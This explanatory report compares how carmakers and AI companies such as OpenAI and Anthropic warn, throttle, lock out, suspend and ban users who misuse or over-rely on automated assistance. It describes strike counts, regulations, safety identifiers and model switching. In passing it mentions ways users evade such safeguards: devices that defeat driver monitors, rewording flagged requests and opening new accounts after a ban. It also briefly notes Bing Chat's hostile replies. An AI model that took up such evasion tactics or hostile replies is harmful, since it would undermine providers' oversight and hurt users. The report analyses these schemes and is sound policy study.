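# Withdrawing AI assistance from users who repeatedly misuse or over-rely on it

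## What it means to withdraw assistance from a user

Some companies now withdraw automated assistance from customers who misuse it. Carmakers switch off automatic steering when a driver stops paying attention. AI companies warn, suspend and ban people who break their rules, including both chatbot users and developers who access a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Users can lose assistance for the rest of a drive or permanently.

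In *A Tesla Model Y put me in the self-driving penalty box*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024) described a mild case. Lee was in the third hour of testing Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software, around San Francisco when the car began to beep loudly. The screen displayed "Autosteer unavailable for the rest of this drive" and an instruction to hold the wheel and drive manually. Lee could still drive the car, but had to steer it by hand until the trip ended.

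In the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a ChatGPT user reported that OpenAI had permanently deactivated their account for an "incredibly confusing reason". The company rejected an appeal and said it would accept no others. This is the user's version, and outsiders cannot check it against the chats. For some violations, OpenAI may warn the user first. It says on its help pages that it may permanently close an account if the problem continues after a warning.

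### Two meanings of "misuse"

Tesla penalizes drivers for inattention, while OpenAI closes accounts over conduct it considers harmful. People who write about automation call both "misuse", which causes a fair amount of confusion.

The older sense of "misuse" comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used four terms to describe how people deal with automation. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch the automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Under these definitions, a person can misuse automation without meaning harm or breaking a rule.

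Later researchers kept the vocabulary. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treated misuse as inadvertent. Their example was the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Their example of disuse was paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, noted that operators often make both kinds of error. Much of this misuse and disuse results from honest mistakes. The book chapter *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists among the causes failing to notice that a manual alternative exists and misjudging how useful the automation is.

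AI companies use "misuse" to mean harmful use rather than overreliance. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is meant to stop people using its products to create or contribute to "real-world harm", and it prohibits uses ranging from weapons and malware to fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. A person can break these rules while judging the model's abilities accurately, and someone who believes everything a chatbot writes usually breaks none of them. One requirement comes close to a rule against overreliance. When a model's recommendation concerns matters such as an individual's medical treatment or legal rights, a qualified person must meaningfully review it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. A clinic that passed such recommendations to patients without that review would violate the policy.

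It is simplest to adopt the companies' definition of misuse, which is use that the provider forbids because it is harmful or dangerous. Over-reliance is trusting a system more than its performance warrants, or supervising it less than it needs.

In cars, misuse and over-reliance largely coincide. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible. A driver who stops watching is over-relying on the system and also doing what the manufacturer forbids. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that rates cars, distinguishes intentional from unintentional misuse. Some drivers have watched videos or napped at motorway speed (IIHS, 2022), while others let their minds wander. A penalty that suits drivers who nap may do little for those whose minds wander, and this problem recurs in most of the evidence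 on lockouts.

### The ladder of responses

Providers usually start with a mild measure and move to stricter ones if the behaviour continues. Companies use different names for the measures, but most fit one of these descriptions.

| Response | What the user loses | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Warning (in a car, an attention reminder) | Nothing yet | At once |
| Lockout | The assistance | After some minutes, or with the trip or session |
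| Suspension | Access | After a fixed period of days or weeks |
| Ban, also called deactivation or termination | Access | No end date, though an appeal may reverse it |
| Throttling | Speed, quantity or capability, while access continues | When the provider lifts it |

A company can throttle a user instead of removing them, by slowing the account down, capping its requests or switching it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes a variant in which the company temporarily applies more sensitive safety filters to people who repeatedly violate its policies. Throttled users keep most legitimate uses, and the company can still see what they do. However, a determined misuser still has a working tool, and a user who gets worse service without an explanation may never connect it with their own behavior.

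Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a sequence for developers that combines the two approaches. Staff may first email the developer to understand what the project is for. Temporary limits on usage can follow, then a temporary suspension and, "as a last resort", permanent closure.

Penalties do not always escalate one step at a time. In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI said that its choice of action depends on the severity of the violation and the user's track record, and that it may terminate an account for an egregious act such as uploading child sexual abuse material. With an API, the model's provider can penalise the developer, and the developer can penalise its own customers. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises developers to "warn, throttle, or suspend" people who repeatedly break the rules.

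### What does not count as withdrawal

Withdrawing assistance from a user is different from declining a single request, after which the chatbot may answer the user's next question as usual. According to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI typically responds to a problematic prompt with a warning or by blocking the answer, and reserves bans for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances". Anthropic says that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

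Limits that apply to everyone are also different from withdrawing assistance from a user. Autosteer, Tesla's automatic lane-keeping feature, generally works only between 18 and 85 miles per hour, regardless of how the driver has behaved. Other restrictions depend on the state of an account rather than its owner's conduct, although they can look the same as a punishment to the person locked out. For example, OpenAI may restrict access because somebody else seems to have broken into the account, or because the owner has not completed an age check.

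Companies often announce all of these measures together. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced new violence safeguards for ChatGPT. Some, such as giving less detail about past mass attacks, apply to everyone, "regardless of a user's age", according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) also describes more conservative answers for people whose recent chats show warning signs of violence, which amounts to throttling based on conduct. *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone appears to fixate on violence (a lockout), and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account after several such chats.

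### Four settings

The designer of a penalty scheme has to decide what triggers a penalty, how long it lasts, how much assistance it removes, and how the user gets back to a clean record.

A single act or a running count of violations may trigger withdrawal. A recorded violation that counts towards a heavier penalty is a strike, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". It also matters which acts the provider leaves out of the count. In its manual for *Autosteer*, Tesla assures drivers that taking over the steering does not count against them. If it did, they would have a reason to hesitate when they need to take over.

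A withdrawal can last from minutes to forever, and a longer one differs from a short one in more than severity. A driver-assistance lockout for the rest of a drive begins within moments of the lapse that caused it, while a week's suspension also covers later trips on which the driver might have been attentive.

Outsiders most easily overlook how much a withdrawal covers. Tesla's suspension removes automatic steering but leaves on all active safety features and the cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. OpenAI can remove only the ability to share a conversation by link. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email. Anthropic lets banned users log in to delete their accounts and, with some restrictions, export their data, according to *Safeguards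 warnings and appeals*. Withdrawals also differ in whether billing stops. In InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man’s Full Self-Driving For 5 Days*, one owner complained of losing the software for five days in October 2025 while the $100-a-month subscription continued.

How long strikes stay on record affects which users are eventually suspended. A scheme like Tesla's suspends a driver at five strikes and erases a strike after 3.5 days without another. A driver who earns one strike every four days never has more than one on record and could go on like that for years. A driver who earns one every three days behaves only slightly worse, but reaches the fifth strike twelve days after the first. A short forgiveness period therefore mainly suspends people for bursts of bad driving, while a long one would also suspend those who lapse steadily at a low rate. Anthropic's version is looser. It removes the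 stricter filters after a period of "no or few violations", so a user can commit a few violations and still have the filters removed.

### What a penalty can achieve

A provider may withdraw assistance to prevent misuse while the penalty lasts, to deter misuse afterwards, or to teach the user a rule they did not know or had not taken seriously. Defenders of these schemes tend to treat the three aims as one, although each depends on different conditions.

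Prevention does not depend on the user's state of mind, because a driver without automatic steering cannot over-rely on it. Whether the rest of the trip is safer depends on how that person drives by hand. The IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in 2022 that there was no evidence that partial automation made driving safer. If so, most drivers lose little besides comfort in a lockout. A drowsy driver who now has to steer alone is a harder case. With chatbots, prevention works only if the user has nowhere else to go. Anthropic forbids people to get around a ban by opening a new account or using an existing one, which suggests that bans alone are not enough to keep people out. When misuse moves to where nobody monitors it instead of stopping, this is called displacement.

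A penalty deters people only if they know about it and think they are likely to be caught, which is one reason for Tesla to show drivers how many strikeouts they have left. They must also be able to choose to behave differently. Alexandra Mueller, who led the IIHS's work on rating these systems, observed that minds wander even among drivers who understand what the automation cannot do, because it is harder to stay attentive while waiting for a problem than while driving. Since drivers don't choose to let their minds wander, it is unclear how much the threat of a penalty can prevent it.

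Withdrawing assistance to teach users makes more sense when they have made an honest mistake. A driver who thought the car could drive unsupervised learns otherwise at the first lockout, if the reason is clear. Tesla displays the reason ("Driver attention warnings ignored"), but the ChatGPT user on the forum was baffled. A ban also leaves little opportunity to apply a lesson. People may instead learn what the monitoring detects and how to evade it.

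These effects would produce different patterns of misuse. If a penalty only prevents misuse, the misuse returns as soon as the penalty ends. If it deters the user, misuse stays low for as long as the user expects detection, but returns on a system without monitoring. If it has taught the user something, misuse should stay low even without monitoring. A fall in recorded strikes is equally consistent with deterrence and teaching, and also with a user who has learned to hide misuse.

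### Two kinds of error

Withdrawing assistance depends on telling who has misused the system, and providers get that wrong in two ways. A false positive occurs when the provider flags or punishes a user who did nothing wrong. Tesla senses a driver's hands mainly through slight resistance at the steering wheel, so an attentive driver with a very light grip might get an undeserved reminder. A false negative is misuse that the provider misses. The IIHS concedes that no technology can determine whether someone's mind is on driving; a camera can confirm only that the eyes and head point the right way. OpenAI likewise acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* that a person planning violence may never mention the target, means or timing in a chat.

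Anthropic admits to both missing violations and stopping innocent requests. A company can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. A more sensitive filter, for example, catches more violations but also stops more innocent requests. Parasuraman and Riley found that designers of alarms often set the same trade-off without considering how frequently the condition occurs. Where few users misuse a system, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more innocent people than guilty ones.

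A penalty can also affect the wrong person even when the detector works perfectly. Tesla counts the strikeouts of anyone who drives the car, so a parent can lose Autosteer for a week because of a teenager's habits. Anthropic bases its API warnings on violations across a customer's entire account, so a developer may receive one for what other people typed. When Anthropic puts an organisation on hold, even members whose own accounts are in good standing lose access to it.

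## How cars lock out inattentive drivers

Most carmakers that lock out inattentive drivers do so for the rest of the trip. Tesla also keeps a count across trips and suspends repeat offenders. Regulators in Europe and China have focused on the short lockout and have recently begun to set its minimum length.

### Tesla's strikeouts

Tesla explains its current rule in the owner's manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. A cabin camera checks whether the driver is watching the road and has hands free to take the wheel. In hands-free operation, drivers don't have to hold the wheel, but they may not hold anything else. If the camera cannot see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the display periodically prompts the driver to apply slight force to the wheel. If the driver repeatedly looks away, a message to pay attention appears until the driver looks back.

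Drivers who keep ignoring these prompts get a series of stronger warnings. If they ignore those too, the car disables Full Self-Driving for the rest of the drive and tells them to steer. If the driver still does nothing, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

Each such lockout counts as one strikeout, which expires after 3.5 days without another. A driver with five strikeouts on record loses both Full Self-Driving and Autosteer for a week. A strikeout ends the assistance for the rest of the trip, so a driver can get only one per trip, even by looking at a phone throughout a six-hour journey. A commuter who gets one every morning from Monday to Friday is suspended for a week.

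Tesla does not give the timing in seconds for any of these steps, and it describes the trigger in two slightly different ways. In one passage, drivers lose the system for ignoring the warnings, and in another, for receiving several of them. Under the first wording, a driver who looks up at every beep and then goes back to the phone might never lose the system.

During a suspension, cruise control can still manage the car's speed, but the driver has to steer and so has to watch the road.

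Tesla is much harsher on drivers who use a device to defeat the attention checks or to make the car register somebody in the driver's seat. This breaks the terms of use, and Tesla may permanently disable the feature on that vehicle and ban future use. It mentions no count or forgiveness period for this offence.

Drivers must watch a video and pass a short quiz before using Full Self-Driving for the first time. Tesla describes no such step for drivers returning from a suspension. The suspension ends automatically after a week, so drivers have to work out any lessons from it for themselves.

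### How Tesla's rule changed

Tesla at first used only the trip lockout. Under its version 8.0 software, released in 2016, drivers who ignored three audible warnings within an hour lost Autosteer until they parked, and no warnings or penalties carried over to the next trip.

Tesla introduced strikes with FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving. According to Not a Tesla App, a news site for owners, a driver with three strikes could not use the software on city streets until Tesla chose to reset the count. Testers had expected a reset with each new version but did not get one. Because the penalty had no end date, it was closer to a ban than a suspension, even though Tesla could lift it for everyone at once. Tesla did so at the end of 2021 with version 10.8.1, which also raised the limit from three strikes to five. The site suggested at the time that strikes should expire after a set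 period, such as 30 days.

Tesla later gave the penalty a fixed length, first about two weeks and then, around the time of its 2023 Autopilot recall, one week. It also began forgiving one strike per week, a change that Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* dates to May 2024. In September 2025, with software version 2025.32, the company halved the period to 3.5 days. Cars without a cabin camera had a stricter limit of three strikes.

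Apart from the recall, nearly all of these changes made the penalty lighter and more predictable. A tester in 2021 couldn't know when a strike would disappear, but a driver who strikes out on a Monday morning now knows that the record will be clean again on Thursday evening. This is fairer and should make the threat easier to understand, though drivers also know exactly how long they have to be careful.

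### What the shorter forgiveness period allows

A driver who strikes out every four days, or about 91 times a year, avoids suspension under the current rule because each strikeout expires before the next. Under the earlier seven-day rule, strikeouts on days 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 would all still have been on record on day 16, when the suspension would have begun.

If lapses were evenly spaced, the seven-day rule allowed a driver up to about 52 lockouts a year without a suspension. A 3.5-day period allows about 104.

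Real drivers are less regular than this, and irregular drivers do worse under the rule. If strikeouts come at random, still averaging one every four days, and each clean period clears one, the next strikeout has a 58% chance of arriving before the last has expired. The count therefore rises more often than it falls. On average it reaches five about 38 days after the first strikeout, compared with 20 days under the seven-day rule. For a driver who averages one strikeout a week, it takes about seven months on average, compared with about eight weeks under the seven-day rule.

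As Tesla words the rule, the 3.5 days are calendar days, including days when the car isn't driven. Somebody who drives only at weekends can strike out every Saturday and start each weekend with a clean record, without having driven attentively in between. Tesla North described the 2024 version as forgiving one strike per week "of FSD use". That would be a better test if Tesla applied it literally, because a driver would have to use the system properly to clear a strike.

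### The United Nations regulation

Tesla sets its own penalty, but in many countries carmakers also have to meet a legal minimum. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), drawn up at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers "driver control assistance systems", its name for Level 2 driver assistance. A manufacturer has to show an approval authority that the system complies before the authority approves the vehicle type. The regulation places no duties on drivers. UNECE's rules on assisted driving are relevant to the EU, Russia and Japan but do not apply in the United States or Canada, according to *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group.

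The regulation sets a deadline for each step after a driver stops paying attention while travelling faster than 10 km/h. The table gives the deadlines in the original version, in seconds from the start of the lapse.

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 | 5, or 10 if the eyes are on the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 | 15 to 20 |
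| Order to take control | 13 | No separate limit |
| Automatic stop procedure begins | 18 | 25 to 30 |

Carmakers may act earlier or skip steps. A car at 120 km/h travels about 170 metres before it must give the first request to look at the road, and 600 metres before it must start stopping by itself.

This is still much stricter than the older UN Regulation 79. Mütze explains that the older regulation required a car only to check for hands on the wheel. The car could wait 15 seconds before the first warning and 30 before a louder one, and the system did not have to switch itself off until a minute had passed, during which a car at 120 km/h travels two kilometres. In some cars, a weight hung on the steering wheel was enough to pass the check.

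Mütze nevertheless thought five seconds was too long. A 2006 study of everyday driving had found that looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's separate rules on distraction warnings already required them after 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. The timing of the first request also affects penalties, because lapses that end before it are not counted. Under the regulation, a driver's eyes can count as back on the road after as little as 0.2 seconds of looking at it, although manufacturers must have some way of dealing with repeated short glances.

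The original version of paragraph 5.5.4.2.8.1 requires the manufacturer to prevent the driver from reactivating the system until the car has been restarted, at least when inattention has led to more than one automatic stop procedure. This is a very high threshold. In a car built to the bare minimum, a driver could look away for 17 seconds, take the wheel when ordered to, switch the system back on and repeat this for the whole journey. The regulation would not require a lockout because the car would never begin to stop by itself.

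### The 30-minute lockout

The next version, called the 01 series of amendments, closed most of this gap. The EU published it on 26 September 2025, and the Spanish text is available from Spain's official gazette, the BOE. The system must now stay off for at least 30 minutes, and several things can trigger this:

- a single automatic stop procedure;
- a second order to take control, at the latest;
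- a third escalated request within 30 minutes, at the latest.

A driver can now be locked out for looking away for eight seconds on three occasions in half an hour, even if they respond each time. The manufacturer must also decide how many ordinary requests for attention are too many, and justify that limit to the approval authority.

The 30 minutes run while the powertrain is on. This seems to mean that drivers cannot wait out the lockout with the car switched off, or end it by restarting, as they could under the original version. The car must also ask them, no later than when they switch it off, to read the manufacturer's information on how to use the system. Of all these rules, this comes closest to using the lockout to teach, though drivers don't have to read the information.

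Several requirements are evidently meant to catch drivers who satisfy the monitor without paying attention. A system must be designed so that a driver cannot answer a request to hold the wheel by just tapping it. If a driver looks up after a warning and looks away again almost at once, the next warning must come immediately. The hands-free mode must also react when the driver's gaze has not moved for a significant time, which could mean the driver is staring blankly.

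In return, carmakers got permission for hands-free driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h. In that mode, the car must first tell a driver who looks away to watch the road after 3.5 seconds at top speed, rising to five seconds at 60 km/h and below. Mütze had asked for 3.5 seconds in general, so the critics partly got what they wanted, but in a mode where the driver has even less to do.

### The 2026 amendments

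A 02 series followed in June 2026, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. It lets cars start manoeuvres themselves in more situations, including during hands-free driving, and strengthens driver monitoring. ETSC had objected to the draft in January. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that people pay less attention as systems become more capable. Like the IIHS, it also argues that monitoring a driver's eyes cannot show whether their mind is wandering, a limit that the regulation's introduction acknowledges.

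The negotiations also showed that the rules had little evidence behind them and that governments had rewritten the lockout rule within about a year without first measuring the original's effects. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China's representative asked whether any evidence showed that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before changing them again. Norway's representative raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not a response to safety problems in the previous one. The chair of the parent committee said that the committee would welcome safety data from all delegations.

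Drafting continued on the older versions, which still matter for cars approved under them. GlobalAutoRegs notes that a supplement to the original version would amend the paragraph on disabling the system. The committee sent it to a vote in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). Another supplement, to the 01 series, would extend hands-free driving to some roads that resemble motorways. GlobalAutoRegs lists no change to the 30-minute lockout in that supplement.

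Tesla's system may soon be more widely available in Europe. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU member states may vote on the system, now called "Tesla Assisted Driving", as early as 15 December 2026.

### China's standard

China has followed the UN work closely while writing its own mandatory standard. One pressing reason for the standard was a crash in March 2025 that killed three people in a Xiaomi SU7 whose driver had misused the assistance system. The crash raised public doubts about how companies advertised such systems. Ge (2025), in *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*, reported that September that the draft required the system to give graded warnings when the driver's hands left the wheel or eyes left the road, and to disable itself for at least 30 minutes if the warnings had no effect. The draft was mostly consistent with the UN regulation.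 One difference was that the car would have to confirm after every start whether the driver had completed training on the system.

The final standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) describes separate requirements for basic single-lane systems, basic multi-lane systems and systems that follow a navigation route. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the standard also has rules on user instructions and training. Neither article gives a lockout length, so the 30-minute lockout is confirmed only for the draft. Whatever the length, the standard will affect many drivers, because 70% of new passenger cars in China have combined driver assistance, according to Gasgoo.

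### General Motors, Ford and the IIHS

In the United States, where the UN regulation does not apply, carmakers have more freedom. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise both allow hands-free driving on mapped highways while a camera watches the driver. If the driver stops paying attention, Super Cruise flashes a light bar on the steering wheel, first green and then red, and then gives a voice prompt. If the driver still does not react, the car slows to a stop and contacts GM's OnStar service, and Super Cruise stays off until the driver restarts the car. BlueCruise also warns the driver before slowing the car.

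The IIHS has tried to set a common standard through its ratings. If a driver ignores all warnings, it wants the car to slow down, call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. In its first ratings of these safeguards, published in March 2024, it graded 11 of 14 systems poor, including BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Super Cruise got the second-lowest grade, marginal. A poor rating may embarrass a manufacturer but does not keep a car off the market.

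### How the lockouts compare

| Scheme | What triggers a lockout | How long it lasts | Further penalty for repeated lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Ignoring a series of warnings | Rest of the trip | One week's suspension after five; each expires after 3.5 days without another |
| UN Regulation 171, original version | More than one automatic stop procedure | Until the car is restarted | None required |
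| UN Regulation 171, 01 series | One automatic stop procedure, a second order to take control, or a third escalated request in 30 minutes | At least 30 minutes with the powertrain on | None required |
| China, 2025 draft | Warnings that have no effect | At least 30 minutes | None reported |
| GM Super Cruise | Ignoring the final warning | Until the car is restarted | None publicised |
| IIHS criteria | Ignoring all warnings | Rest of the drive | None required |

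BlueCruise is not in the table because slowing the car is an emergency response, which counts as a lockout only if the system then stays off.

Of the systems covered here, only Tesla's penalises a pattern of inattention over several days. Under the 01 series, a driver who is locked out on every long journey gets the same 30 minutes each time. Tesla would eventually suspend that driver if the journeys were close enough together. However, the UN rule can lock out drivers who respond to every warning but need many of them, which Tesla's system may not do.

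A lockout for the rest of the trip also affects drivers unequally. Someone who lapses ten minutes into a five-hour drive loses assistance for almost five hours, while someone who lapses ten minutes from home loses it for only ten minutes. Tired drivers are more likely to lapse towards the end of a trip, when the lockout would be shortest. A fixed 30-minute lockout treats early and late lapses more equally. If the remaining time carries over when the car is switched off, a commuter who triggers the lockout five minutes before reaching work has no assistance for the first 25 minutes of the drive home, which could be the whole drive.

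## How AI companies warn, restrict and ban users

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, list the uses they forbid and the penalties they may impose. Their policies and help pages do not set a number of warnings before a ban or a date when an old warning stops counting. Tesla drivers, by contrast, can look up how many strikeouts lead to a suspension and when each one expires.

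### What draws a warning or a ban

OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists common reasons for warnings, including producing forbidden content, trying to bypass the safety filters and misusing the platform, for example by sending spam or sharing API keys. After a warning, the user has a specified time to deal with the problem before OpenAI may deactivate the account, but the page gives no standard length for this period.

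OpenAI moves faster when it suspects violence. Its software flags an account or conversation, and trained staff read the flagged messages in context, including any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI does not say how long a flagged account may wait for this review. If the reviewers find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Cars lock drivers out without human review, which is easier to justify when the penalty ends with the trip.

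Anthropic may warn, throttle, suspend or terminate anyone it suspects of violating its policy, and it sets no order for these steps. Repeated violations are one reason for a ban, but Anthropic also bans people for breaching its terms of service or creating an account from a place where it does not offer Claude, so someone can lose access without having misused the model. Giving a banned person access is also a violation, so a colleague who lends them an account risks a penalty.

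Whether an act counts as misuse can depend on who does it. Anthropic forbids breaking into computer systems but allows security testing by people who own the system or have its owner's permission. It may also agree on different restrictions with some government customers. Software often cannot determine from the request alone whether the user has permission.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes changes to its rules that took effect on 12 November. The company added a section on deceptive campaigns after finding state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Anthropic had already prohibited this, but the rules were spread across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation.

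Google has a more orderly sequence of steps for developers, from an email to permanent closure, but it does not commit to taking any of them. Microsoft said in its 2025 documentation for Azure OpenAI, through which it sells OpenAI's models to businesses, that it would email customers about confirmed abuse. It would usually let them explain or fix the problem before suspending them, unless the abuse was severe or recurring.

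Companies have a good reason to use discretion when they warn, restrict or ban users. If a company published a limit of five strikes, a person seeking weapons instructions would know they could try four times without being banned. But without a published limit, users who break a rule by accident cannot tell how close they are to a ban.

### Notice and appeals

OpenAI puts an appeal link in the email that announces the penalty, and users who cannot find the email can fill in a form online. The company asks for account details and any relevant context. It also asks for the dates and amounts of unfamiliar card charges, which would help someone whose account had been hijacked. Users must log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review from the same screen. Neither company commits to a deadline for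 replying, and Anthropic has warned that replies are taking longer than normal after a recent launch.

Users need to know what they are accused of to appeal effectively. In the OpenAI forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer who used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for ordinary business software complained that OpenAI had never identified the offending prompt. The reply to the appeal did not name the relevant rule either. Users can't learn much from a warning like this, though OpenAI may be vague because a precise explanation would also help people trying to evade detection.

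When OpenAI bans a teenager for violent threats or acts of violence, it also alerts parents with linked accounts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. The company had promised stronger safety measures after reports that it had banned the account of the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting in Canada without telling the authorities. The case exposed a weakness of bans, because once OpenAI closes an account, it can no longer see what the person is planning there, so it matters whether anyone else knows.

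### Enforcement through an API

Penalties are harder to aim when people use a model through someone else's application. OpenAI sees the account of the developer who sends the requests, and thousands of end users may stand behind it. OpenAI introduced a procedure for this with GPT-5, released in August 2025, mainly to stop people obtaining hazardous biological and chemical information. OpenAI describes these steps:

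1. Software assigns each request to a level of risk.
2. If a developer's organisation repeatedly reaches a high level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5.

If one of the 20,000 students using a tutoring application keeps asking how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the developer has about a week to find that student. If it fails, all 20,000 lose the tutor.

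OpenAI uses a safety identifier, a code that an application's developer attaches to each request to show which end user it came from. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the code by hashing the person's username or email address, which always turns the same input into the same string of characters. This lets OpenAI recognise a returning user without learning who they are. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user has violated its policies, it blocks that identifier without blocking the application's other users. The developer can have OpenAI's warnings and blocks sent to its own support staff, who know which customer the code belongs to.

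Other providers can use such codes too. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how developers who reach several companies' models through Vercel can pass them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Identifiers are optional, and they work only if the developer sends the same one through every API and in every session, because OpenAI does not carry it over. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI suggests using a session identifier, but a blocked visitor could presumably get a new one by starting a new session. OpenAI also asks developers to stop blocked people from opening new accounts. Even if developers do this, a blocked person may be able to move to another application built on the same model. A developer whose users keep breaking the rules can still lose access for its whole organisation.

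OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a separate procedure for models that the company rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, including GPT-6 Cyber. Here too, identifiers can limit the penalty to one person, but the seven days mean something different.

| | Biology and chemistry checks | Cybersecurity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Who may lose access if the developer sends no identifiers | The whole organisation | The whole organisation |
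| Who may lose access if it sends them | One end user | One end user, after human review and warnings |
| Meaning of the seven days | Usual deadline for the risky requests to stop | Length of the suspension |
| How a blocked end user gets access back | OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier | By waiting, or sooner if the developer contacts support |

If OpenAI applies its biology block to a student by mistake, the student stays blocked even if OpenAI later agrees that it was wrong. The developer could in principle issue the student a new code, but the same workaround would also work for someone who deserved the block.

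Some businesses have an agreement under which OpenAI does not retain their data. For these customers, the cybersecurity system also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

Anthropic bases its API warnings on thresholds for a customer's whole account, but its help page does not specify whether these thresholds use the number of violations or their share of all requests. Using the number would penalise large applications for their size. If one user in 10,000 tries something forbidden each week, an application with a million users will have 100 such users a week, while one with a thousand users will have one about every ten weeks. Using the share would be fairer to large applications, but a single persistent user could push a small one over the limit.

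### Slower answers and weaker models

Companies also restrict what a chatbot will do without closing anyone's account. In February 2023, Microsoft limited all Bing Chat users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day after long conversations produced strange and hostile replies. Newer restrictions depend on what a particular user has asked.

The mildest restriction is a delay. Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still producing it. If OpenAI suspects an API user of breaking the rules, it may hold the answer back until it has run more checks. If the answer fails them, the user sees none of it.

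ChatGPT and Codex have similar checks for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that seeing a notice about a check does not mean they have violated a policy. If an answer is withheld, it suggests asking for something narrower and leaving out unnecessary exploit details or laboratory procedures. This advice is useful to honest users but may also show dishonest ones what triggers a check, though OpenAI adds that rewording a forbidden request does not make it allowed.

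Some of these checks have applied to a user's account as well as to individual requests. In June 2026, OpenAI told users who thought a block was a mistake that giving the response a thumbs-down would not immediately remove account-level checks.

A stronger measure is to pass the user's request to a weaker model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune (February 2026) reported was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but chose to be cautious. It acknowledged that its monitoring might affect legitimate developers and security professionals while it adjusted the system.

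Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide on a developer's personal site, explained that when the software detects suspicious activity, it sends the request to the less capable GPT-5.2 and displays a notice. After repeated flags, OpenAI may send all of that user's requests to the weaker model, including harmless ones, until the restriction lifts or the user clears the flags through an identity and trust check.

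Restricting the whole account can help even when software checks every request, because the software misses some harmful ones. Suppose it catches 90% of them. Someone who makes 20 harmful requests will get two through on average. If the third flag moves the whole account to a weaker model, that average falls to about 0.33 before the restriction begins. But if the software also flags 1% of harmless requests and flags never expire, an honest developer who makes 20 requests a day will reach the third flag after about 15 working days and then have the weaker model for everything. A forgiveness period would help that developer, as it helps Tesla drivers who offend only occasionally.

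### Anthropic's model switching

Anthropic's system mainly acts on individual conversations. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for risky requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic reruns it on a less capable Opus model and labels the answer with that model's name. The model selector then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and other material that Claude reads, so a document the user didn't write can trigger the switch.

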